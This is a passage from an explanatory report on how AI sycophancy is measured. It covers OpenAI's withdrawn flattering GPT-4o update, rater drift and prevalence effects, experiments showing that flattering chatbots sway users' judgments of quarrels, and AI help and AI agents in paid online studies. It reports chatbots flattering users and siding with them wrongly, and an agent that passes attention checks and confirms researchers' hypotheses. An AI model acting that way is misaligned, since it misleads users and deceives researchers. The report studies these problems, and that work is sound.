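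The test also showed only how HH compared with other versions. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. If OpenAI had compared HH with GG, as seems likely, even asking testers directly which was more flattering wouldn't have revealed that both flattered too much.

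It is less clear what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never listed it as a formal finding. In either case, managers gave more weight to favourable figures from users than to a few people's misgivings.

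Users began complaining as soon as the update was public. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The complaints came from the most vocal of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so they don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users liked. Most may have enjoyed the flattery even though a minority hated it.

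### New tests after the withdrawal

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. In its first post, it had said it would revise how it collects feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

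These changes are sensible, but they make it harder to compare models tested before and after them. An expert tester who knows that flattery can stop a release will probably look for it and report it more often. Volunteers for early testing may be more enthusiastic or more critical than the users in an ordinary A/B test, which would be a composition change. The two posts don't give the wording of any question or the rules for scoring an answer, so outsiders can't judge how much a later sycophancy score depends on the wording or the rules.

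### The same answers under a new instruction

In an invented example, a developer saves 1,000 answers from one model and asks raters to flag any answer with a serious problem. A year later, the developer asks raters to flag any answer that praises or agrees with the user too much.

| Type of answer | Number | Flagged under the first instruction | Flagged under the second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
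| Blatantly flattering | 100 | 40 (40%) | 90 (90%) |
| Mildly flattering | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Not flattering | 700 | 7 (1%) | 28 (4%) |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **57 (5.7%)** | **218 (21.8%)** |

The share of flagged answers almost quadruples although the answers haven't changed, which is an example of mimicking. The raters aren't necessarily wrong in either year, since many may have noticed the mild flattery from the start without thinking it a serious problem.

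Now suppose the developer releases a new model that gives only 20 blatantly flattering answers per 1,000 but still 200 mildly flattering ones. Under the second instruction, raters flag 14.9% of its answers, compared with 21.8% when they re-rate the old model's saved answers, so the new model is less sycophantic. It would seem far more sycophantic if its 14.9% were compared with the old model's published score of 5.7%, which came from the first instruction.

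The developer couldn't avoid this work by converting the old scores with a fixed factor, because the second instruction multiplies the old model's rate by 3.8 but would multiply the new model's by 5.8, from 2.6% to 14.9%. The factors differ because the instruction most affects the scoring of mild flattery, which makes up a larger share of the new model's flattery than of the old model's.

### Helpfulness first, then truthfulness

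New instructions can also change which of two answers people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an early example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare models' answers. While they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first.

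Under an exception in the final instructions, contractors were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. The researchers wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritizing them in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request.

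A user might ask for a sales pitch for a business plan that contains a false claim. One answer repeats the claim in an enthusiastic, polished pitch, while the other corrects the claim and offers a less polished pitch. A contractor could reasonably choose the first answer under the training instructions and the second under the final ones.

The paper doesn't report how many choices the new priorities reversed. The change doesn't undermine its main result, that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 85% of the time, because the contractors judged both models under the same instructions. But anyone who combined the training comparisons with the final evaluations to measure progress would be mixing two standards. The rate at which contractors agreed with one another (about 73% for those who produced the training data) wouldn't reveal this problem, since people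 can agree just as often under either set of priorities.

OpenAI's contractors at first judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. None of the 12 items in the published list concerns flattery, so a flattering answer could lose marks only for another fault, such as being untrue.

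In a more recent project, people's labels changed considerably after much less new guidance. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 social influence techniques, including flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues and then attended a session to ask questions and clear up misunderstandings. After labelling about 175 more, they labelled the first 30 again.

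The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have found no drift. But on average, people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique, and 74.5% for flattery. Psychologists and communication experts found 11% more techniques per dialogue the second time, while the teenagers, parents and teachers found 6% fewer.

The flattery in these dialogues was between characters, not from an AI to its user. Every group also took part in the question session, so its influence can't be separated from practice or ordinary inconsistency. Still, experts and non-experts showed opposite trends, which suggests that developers shouldn't assume different groups of raters will drift in the same way.

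### Categories that widen as examples become rare

People may change how they apply an instruction even when the instruction stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other.

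When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the group with a constant mixture, judgments hardly changed. Levari and colleagues varied the experiment in six further studies:

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Original experiment with dots | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 39 | They knew that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" widened |
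| 3 | 91 | Some had instructions to be consistent, with or without a possible bonus | "Blue" widened |
| 4 | 37 | For some, the share of blue dots fell suddenly | "Blue" widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | They judged whether faces were threatening | "Threat" widened |
| 7 | 84 | They judged whether research proposals were ethical | "Unethical" widened |

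In the third study, some participants were told to do their best to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and some of these could also win $10 if they were among the five most consistent. On the scale of the statistical model, the shift was 22.0 without the instruction, 27.8 with only the instruction, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the chance of a bonus. The bonus seems to have reduced the shift without removing it, while the instruction alone didn't help. A larger or more certain payment might have worked better.

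Rating AI answers is most like the task in the seventh study, in which people read short proposals for experiments and decided whether to reject them. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. When that share fell to about 4%, people became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one in which researchers would give participants a plant, claim that it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

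The effect can reverse when people learn whether each answer was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People's idea of blue widened as before when they got no feedback, but narrowed when they got feedback after every dot.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback, they suggest, notice that most of their mistakes now come from saying "blue" too readily, so they become more cautious. The widening is also weaker in some tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, feedback again made people more cautious when disease was rare, but the widening without feedback was weak and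 not statistically significant.

### If blatant flattery becomes rarer

These experiments suggest that if developers remove the most blatant flattery from their models, raters who don't get feedback may start to flag mild compliments they would once have accepted. The flagged share would then fall by less than the flattery itself, masking part of the improvement.

In the invented example, the new model gives a fifth as many blatantly flattering answers as the old one and scores 14.9% under the second instruction, compared with the old model's 21.8%. If raters respond by flagging 60% of mildly flattering answers instead of 50%, the new model's score rises to 16.9% and its measured improvement shrinks from 6.9 to 4.9 percentage points. If feedback makes raters more cautious and they flag only 40%, the new model scores 12.9% and its improvement looks larger than it is.

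This could still happen if both models were tested in the same week. If one group sees only the old model's answers and another only the new model's, the second group meets less blatant flattery and may become stricter. Each rater should therefore see answers from both models in random order, so the same standard applies to both. Adding more raters wouldn't help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label medical images, explains that raters who see a similar mix of examples can make similar errors, which don't cancel out in an average.

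No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction on flattery by AI. The closest parallel is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers on language technology. It makes the same prediction for readers who label a small share of examples as annoying, and cites evidence that repetition can make people like something more at first and less after many exposures. An experiment could test these effects by varying how many examples people see before the ones whose ratings are analyzed.

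The effect may not be large for flattery. Levari and colleagues' participants made hundreds of quick judgments in one sitting, and the share of clear examples fell from a half or a third to around 5%. In a sycophancy test, blatant flattery may already be rare, and its decline may take months, with raters doing other work in between. Chatbot Arena's voters did become harsher over many months, but they were judging general quality, and a particular fault becoming rarer may not have been why.

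A wider idea of flattery can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sensibly accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce. Users who have become accustomed to frank answers may likewise have good reason to object to compliments they once ignored.

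## How awareness of flattery changes ratings of flattering answers

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, many people learned that chatbots can flatter their users. Raters who know this may judge a complimentary answer differently from raters who don't, even if both groups have the same instructions. The effect on a model's score depends on which of three things the researcher measures:

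- **Liking** is how highly people rate an answer or the AI that gave it, for example for quality or trustworthiness.
- **Noticing** is whether people recognise that an answer flatters them or takes their side without good reason.
- **Being influenced** is whether the answer changes what people believe or do, such as whether they still intend to apologise after a quarrel.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people rated computers more highly for flattering them, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere. Greater awareness of flattery could therefore change one of the three measurements without changing the others.

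### Flattery that seems objective

The two 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured liking and influence in the same people. In one, 804 participants imagined that a quarrel was their own and read an AI's answer about it. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel with GPT-4o. Everyone then rated the AI, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table compares people who had the sycophantic AI with people who had the non-sycophantic one.

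| Average rating | Read one answer | Discussed their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In their written impressions, some participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", and such remarks were about as common for the non-sycophantic AI. In the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues again found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship.

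People may have rated the flattering answers higher because they disliked harsh criticism, rather than because they enjoyed flattery. In the live experiment, the non-sycophantic AI had instructions to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference in ratings could therefore shrink over time either because people came to dislike flattery or because they became more tolerant of criticism.

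Cheng and colleagues found that the effects did not differ significantly with people's attitudes to AI, how often they used it, or how many AI models they had heard of. But the number of models people have heard of doesn't measure whether they know that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

People often miss sycophancy when nobody has told them to look for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. In interviews afterwards, the vast majority couldn't tell the two apart by their style. They rated both as equally helpful, but felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic one. If so few people notice sycophancy unprompted, raters who are more alert to it could report much more of it in the same answers.

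### A warning above the same chatbot

The most direct evidence on awareness comes from an experiment that changed what people knew about a chatbot but not the chatbot itself. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 Prolific members discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Software randomly assigned each person to see one of four versions of the page:

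- no label
- a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI
- a banner adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The longer warning also lowered ratings of answer quality by 0.14 standard deviations. People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one.

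Neither warning significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that awareness changes people's view of the AI but not its influence on them. The significance tests alone don't establish this, because a significant effect and a nonsignificant one can be almost the same size. The longer warning significantly lowered trust in the chatbot's competence, by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which wasn't significant.

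The researchers had also set a stricter test in advance. They would accept that a warning had no meaningful effect on influence only if the 95% interval ruled out a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for both warnings extended past that limit, to −0.19 and −0.20, so a modest reduction in influence remains possible.

A comparison with the earlier live experiment gives a better reason to think that influence is harder to reduce than liking. Both experiments used the same kinds of conflict, the same number of exchanges and the same instruction to the chatbot to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues published intervals that can be used to convert their results roughly into standard deviations and estimate how much of each effect the longer warning offset.

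| Rating | Effect of the sycophantic AI | Effect of the longer warning | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.33 | −0.14 | 43% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.27 | −0.16 | 59% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.31 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +0.63 | −0.09 | 14% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.26 | −0.01 | None |

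Even if the warning's true effect on people's belief that they were right was −0.20, it would have offset less than a third of the sycophantic AI's effect. The comparison is rough because it combines two groups of participants and measures the sycophantic AI against a critical one. Still, it suggests that people who know about sycophancy become less favourable towards the AI but not much less susceptible to it.

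A banner differs from the awareness that a pool of raters might acquire over several years. It stayed in view throughout the conversation, so it was harder to ignore than a half-remembered news story. But someone who has followed bad advice from a flattering chatbot may have learned more from that experience than they would from a banner.

### People who name flattery as a drawback

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied people who were already worried about sycophancy. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans from Prolific, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Software then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them confident in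 their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured influence by the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. A chatbot that only reinforced people's leanings should have widened this gap. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, that share was 77%, and the gap was about as wide as with no chat. They think the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy.

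Participants also selected the drawbacks they saw in AI, with 456 selecting sycophancy and 513 selecting flattery. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each chatbot changed the gap for people who named the drawback and for people who didn't. The estimates account for differences between tasks and between participants.

| Drawback | Chatbot | Named it | Didn't name it | *p*-value of the difference |
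|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Ordinary | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | More sycophantic | −0.135 | +0.012 | 0.06 |
| Flattery | Ordinary | −0.214 | −0.206 | 0.91 |
| Flattery | More sycophantic | −0.093 | −0.001 | 0.23 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The second row is only weak evidence that worried people alone resisted the extra sycophancy. Although −0.135 differs significantly from zero and +0.012 doesn't, testing that claim requires comparing the two groups with each other. Without the allowance for tasks and participants, the figures are −0.079 and −0.014, with a *p*-value of 0.33.

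The experiment doesn't settle whether awareness makes a difference. Switching from the ordinary to the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations among people who hadn't named sycophancy, but by only 0.08 among those who had. The published breakdown doesn't include a test of whether these two changes differ, and the estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible both with awareness having no effect and with it removing more than half of the influence.

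People who worry about sycophancy may also differ from others in education or in how they use AI, so a significant difference wouldn't have proved that the worry caused it. The paper's main text also places the question about drawbacks after the decisions, while a note to the results places it before them. If the question came afterwards, some people may have named sycophancy as a drawback because they had just spent an hour with chatbots that agreed with them.

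The breakdown covers only people's choices, so it can't show whether worried participants liked the chatbots less. Participants as a whole rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on scales from 1 to 5.

### Benchmark scores and users' approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared human ratings with *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions for AI models. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and one given no such instructions. In one study, 200 people from Prolific each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the AI's feedback.

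| Measurement | Objective | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: correct after a user repeatedly disagreed | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Benchmark: accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Benchmark: told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions after which opinions changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
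| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in emails, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People rated the objective version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the version without instructions for trust. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Ratings of the version without instructions didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version, although their benchmark scores were far apart. Each version had only about 50 raters in the discussion study, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

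The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, which a language model graded. The study had no group without an AI, so it can't show that the conversations caused the opinion changes.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its independence. Either way, approval was a poor measure of sycophancy, because a developer could have made the ordinary model much more sycophantic without seeing a clear change in its ratings.

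The three studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic AI to a critical one. The two later studies added sycophancy to an ordinary chatbot that was already quite sycophantic, and approval stayed level or fell slightly. These results would be consistent if approval rises with sycophancy up to about the level of today's chatbots and then stops rising.

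These results can't establish that people liked flattery in 2025 and had tired of it by 2026, because the participants, tasks, models and alternatives to the sycophantic AI all changed between the studies.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a developer keeps testing the same flattering model while its raters become more aware of sycophancy. On the evidence so far, the three measurements would probably change as follows:

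| Measurement | Likely change in the unchanged model's score | What the developer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Falls | The model has become less helpful |
| Noticing | More answers flagged | The model has become more sycophantic |
| Being influenced | Little change, or a small fall | The model has become slightly less influential |

If the whole pool came to react as people did to the longer warning, the model's quality rating would fall by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which could be large enough to be mistaken for a decline in the model itself. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model score chatbots' answers to 60 standard messages and found no clear trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. So if people's approval of chatbots had fallen over that period, an increase in sycophancy would not be the obvious explanation.

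Raters make the opposite error, missing flattery, when they look only for crude praise and a model flatters more subtly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who identified sycophancy by words such as "Fantastic" and "Perfect". A rater who relies only on such words will miss an answer that calmly lists reasons why someone was right to ignore their sister. Some of the users in the study had better methods, such as comparing the answer with other sources or pretending to be a different person.

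In an invented example, an old model wrongly takes the user's side in 40 of 100 answers, always with lavish praise. Its successor does so equally often, but with lavish praise in only 10 of the 40. If raters flag 90% of the answers with lavish praise as sycophantic, and 10% of those without it, they flag 36 of the old model's answers and 12 of the new model's. Measured sycophancy falls by two-thirds, although the new model misleads just as many people about who was in the wrong.

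Some evidence suggests that calm answers matter as much as lavish ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, of the conversation features they tested, the share of supporting arguments best predicted a conversation's effect on people's choices, and flattering language was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues also found that a friendly style didn't affect people's judgments of who was right. Raters who mark down compliments may therefore be focusing on the part of sycophancy that influences people least.

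Flattering language is also hard to rate consistently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, research assistants' scores for the same conversations had a correlation of only 0.22 for flattery, compared with 0.42 for how much the chatbot agreed with the participant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for people or language models rating an AI, separates some qualities that a single score would combine, including excitement and obsequiousness. People associated excitement, but not obsequiousness, with a good impression of the AI. A developer could remove the obsequious phrases and keep the excitement, and raters might then like the model more even if it still agreed with everything they said.

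Comparing the two models at the same time wouldn't correct the error about subtle flattery, because the raters would look for the same crude cues in both models' answers. The developer would also need to count how often each model sides with people who are in the wrong, and to measure how the answers affect people's beliefs.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these studies had comparable raters judge the same flattering answers before and after sycophancy became widely known, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they compared people with and without a warning in the same period. That comparison shows how awareness can change ratings, but not how much awareness has grown.

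Cheng and colleagues' reading experiment would be worth repeating, because its materials are public and everyone in a condition read the same words. It used four quarrels with four answers to each, and half of the answers were sycophantic. A new group could rate the quality of the same answers and say how far the narrator was in the right. Researchers could then ask whether the answer was flattering. That question should come last, because asking it earlier would warn participants about flattery.

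If people had stopped rating the sycophantic answers higher in quality but those answers still convinced them that they were right, raters would have learned to dislike flattery without learning to resist it. If both effects had shrunk, awareness might offer some protection, although inattention could produce the same result. Checking whether participants remembered the quarrel would help distinguish these two explanations.

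The original results would be an imperfect baseline for a repeat study. Cheng and colleagues' paper mentions the public backlash against GPT-4o, so some participants may already have known about sycophancy. Their estimate of the advantage in quality was also imprecise, at 0.64 points with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.97, so a repeat could miss a moderate change. A repeat would still give later researchers a second dated measurement of how people respond to the same answers.

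## Answers written by chatbots in online studies

Researchers who collect ratings or measure persuasion assume that each participant read the material and gave their own answers. On paid platforms, some responses come from other kinds of respondents:

- An **AI-assisted person** takes part but has a chatbot supply some of the answers.
- An **automated respondent** is a program that completes the study by itself. It may be a simple script or an *AI agent*, a language model that can operate a website.
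- A **bogus respondent** is a person who makes no effort to answer truthfully and only wants the reward.

Poor answers from people are easy to mistake for answers from bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper attributed more than 97% of the responses in an MTurk sample to bots, largely because the responses were poor. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied MTurk accounts with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. They showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal, and 96% gave the Indian English names. They also invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people. These studies are too old to reveal much about today's AI agents.

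### ChatGPT histories matched to Prolific submissions

The most direct evidence on AI assistance comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The study examined 408 Prolific members who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier project and later uploaded their Prolific records. Those records included the start and finish times of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

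The researchers first found 12,564 submissions, or 1.76% of the total, during which the member had sent ChatGPT at least one message. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify from the messages whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer the participant was asked to give. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%). This count includes help that the studies allowed.

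The lead author checked 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the language model on 88. Classification errors can't have hidden a much higher rate of help from ChatGPT during these submissions, because counting every overlap as help would give only 1.76%. Errors matter more for the finding that 68.4% of the members had used ChatGPT for help at least once, because a member with dozens of overlapping submissions could be counted on the basis of a single misclassified one.

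Only 13.5% of members got help on at least 2% of their submissions. Twenty-one people, about 5% of the group, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%.

A chatbot may have helped with only part of an assisted submission. In 40% of these submissions, the member had just one relevant exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically less than a third of the time spent on the study. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% involved choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format, or roughly 0.5% of all submissions. The 0.5% figure is more relevant to persuasion scores, because researchers usually calculate them from ratings.

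Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in the rate of ChatGPT help on submissions over more than three years. This is reassuring about drift, but only among people who were already using ChatGPT. A submission counted only if it fell between the member's first and last ChatGPT messages, so the data for 2023 come from early adopters. Suppose ChatGPT users grew from 20% to 63% of Prolific's members and consistently got help on 1% of their submissions, while everyone else got none. The rate for the whole pool would roughly triple, from 0.2% to about 0.6%, even though the rate among users did not change. Such an increase would still be too small to affect most results.

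### People and chatbots missing from the data

The 408 members weren't a random sample of Prolific. They lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, had completed more than ten studies, and used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of the 2,884 people who met the requirements of the earlier project, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later uploaded valid Prolific records. People with something to hide may have dropped out, but those who uploaded their records had used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, which is some evidence against this.

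Requiring weekly use probably raises the estimate, since about 37% of Prolific members in a follow-up survey used ChatGPT less than once a week. But 76.5% of the 408 members also used another chatbot, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. If members had received as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, the rate would be about 2%. The method also couldn't detect a program that completed entire studies without appearing in a member's ChatGPT history.

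The 1% rate is an average over more than 127,000 studies. Members were more likely to get help with longer and better-paid tasks, and a 14-minute political conversation is longer than many surveys. The rate in persuasion studies like this could therefore be higher unless researchers prevent such help, as Hackenburg and colleagues tried to do by disabling copying and pasting.

Members also had little financial reason to avoid using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for the others. They paid in all 60 cases where the study's visible instructions prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made. The low rate of AI use therefore seems to depend more on members' own habits than on enforcement, and it could rise if those habits changed. A planned trial described in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) would vary payment, sanctions and tools that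 discourage AI use among about 3,000 Prolific members. It could show whether the amount a developer pays affects how many answers come from chatbots.

### Earlier estimates of AI assistance

Earlier published estimates ranged from 0% to 35%. One of the highest comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They asked 161 Prolific members to summarize scientific abstracts and ran the summaries through a detection program. Depending on the calculation, 33% to 35% seemed to come from a language model. A similar test on MTurk a few weeks earlier gave a slightly higher figure.

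The finding that a third of people summarizing abstracts used chatbots is consistent with the 1% rate, because the researchers chose a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Most of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined were probably less tempting to hand to a chatbot. A developer shouldn't assume that a third of its own raters use chatbots, but the rate could be higher than 1% if the study asks for long written explanations.

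Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether they could reduce AI use in a second experiment with 720 people. The estimated share of AI summaries was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.9% when they asked people not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image. New instructions or page designs can therefore change how much of the data comes from chatbots, even if the same people take part.

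Self-reports track AI use poorly. In that experiment, only 11 of 31 people whose summaries contained strong signs of AI use admitted it. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 other Prolific members whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 members answered through a *list experiment*, which hides individual answers. Each person saw a list of statements, with or without one about using AI, and reported only how many were true. The difference in average count between the two versions gave an estimate that 14.2% had used AI, which was not significantly different from the result of asking directly.

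Privacy therefore made little difference, but both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories. If weekly ChatGPT users make up 63% of members and 68% of those users have used it in a study, at least 43% of all members have used it in one. Many people in the survey may have forgotten an occasional question to ChatGPT, or the donors may have been unusually heavy users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes another survey, in which nearly a third of Prolific participants reported using AI to answer survey questions. The gap between the two surveys shows how much such figures depend on the question and the sample.

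Copying and pasting is also an unreliable sign of chatbot use. In a pilot study for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. But Veselovsky and colleagues' detector classified only 55% of the summaries with pasted text as AI-written. People also paste their own words or passages from the task.

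### Automated respondents

Fear of fully automated respondents grew after Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one in 2025. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, according to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. Researchers can therefore no longer treat coherent, attentive answers as proof that a participant is human.

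Westwood showed what an AI agent can do when someone gives it a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a managed platform must also get an account, maintain a believable history and take part repeatedly without attracting attention, which they argue Westwood didn't test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction is sound because the danger depends on how many such agents are actually taking part.

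Two attempts to count chatbot-written answers disagree. In one of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their software flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and inconsistent, unlike those of the AI agents the researchers tested for comparison, so most of them probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

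According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people in a trial. Prolific also paid for the study. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't made it available. A perfect result on known AI systems also can't show how many unfamiliar ones the tool would miss.

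Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms the participants came from. The failure rates were about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Of the people the researchers tested in person, 2.4% failed.

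If 2.4% of online participants also fail by mistake and the tests catch every agent, a failure rate of 6% implies that about 3.7% of Prolific respondents were automated. That is still well above Gordon and colleagues' estimate. But the true share would be lower if people rushing through an online survey fail more often than people sitting in front of a researcher, as they may. Gordon and colleagues also selected participants with high approval ratings, which may have excluded some automated accounts.

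Even a good test can flag more people than AI agents when agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are AI agents and the test catches them all, but 2.4% of the people also fail. The test would flag about 34 respondents, 24 of them human. A researcher who reported the failure rate as the share of AI agents would overstate that share more than threefold.

MTurk had far more suspect responses than Prolific in both studies. Switching between the two platforms could therefore change a developer's test results much more than any trend on Prolific that Sehgal and colleagues could have missed.

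### Careless people and the errors of screening

Careless or dishonest people seem to be a bigger problem than AI on many platforms. Gordon and colleagues found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had several times as much effect as AI agents or AI assistance. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined one of the weaker sources, the Lucid marketplace, which Peyton and colleagues had used during the pandemic. For that study, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults from Lucid in November 2024.

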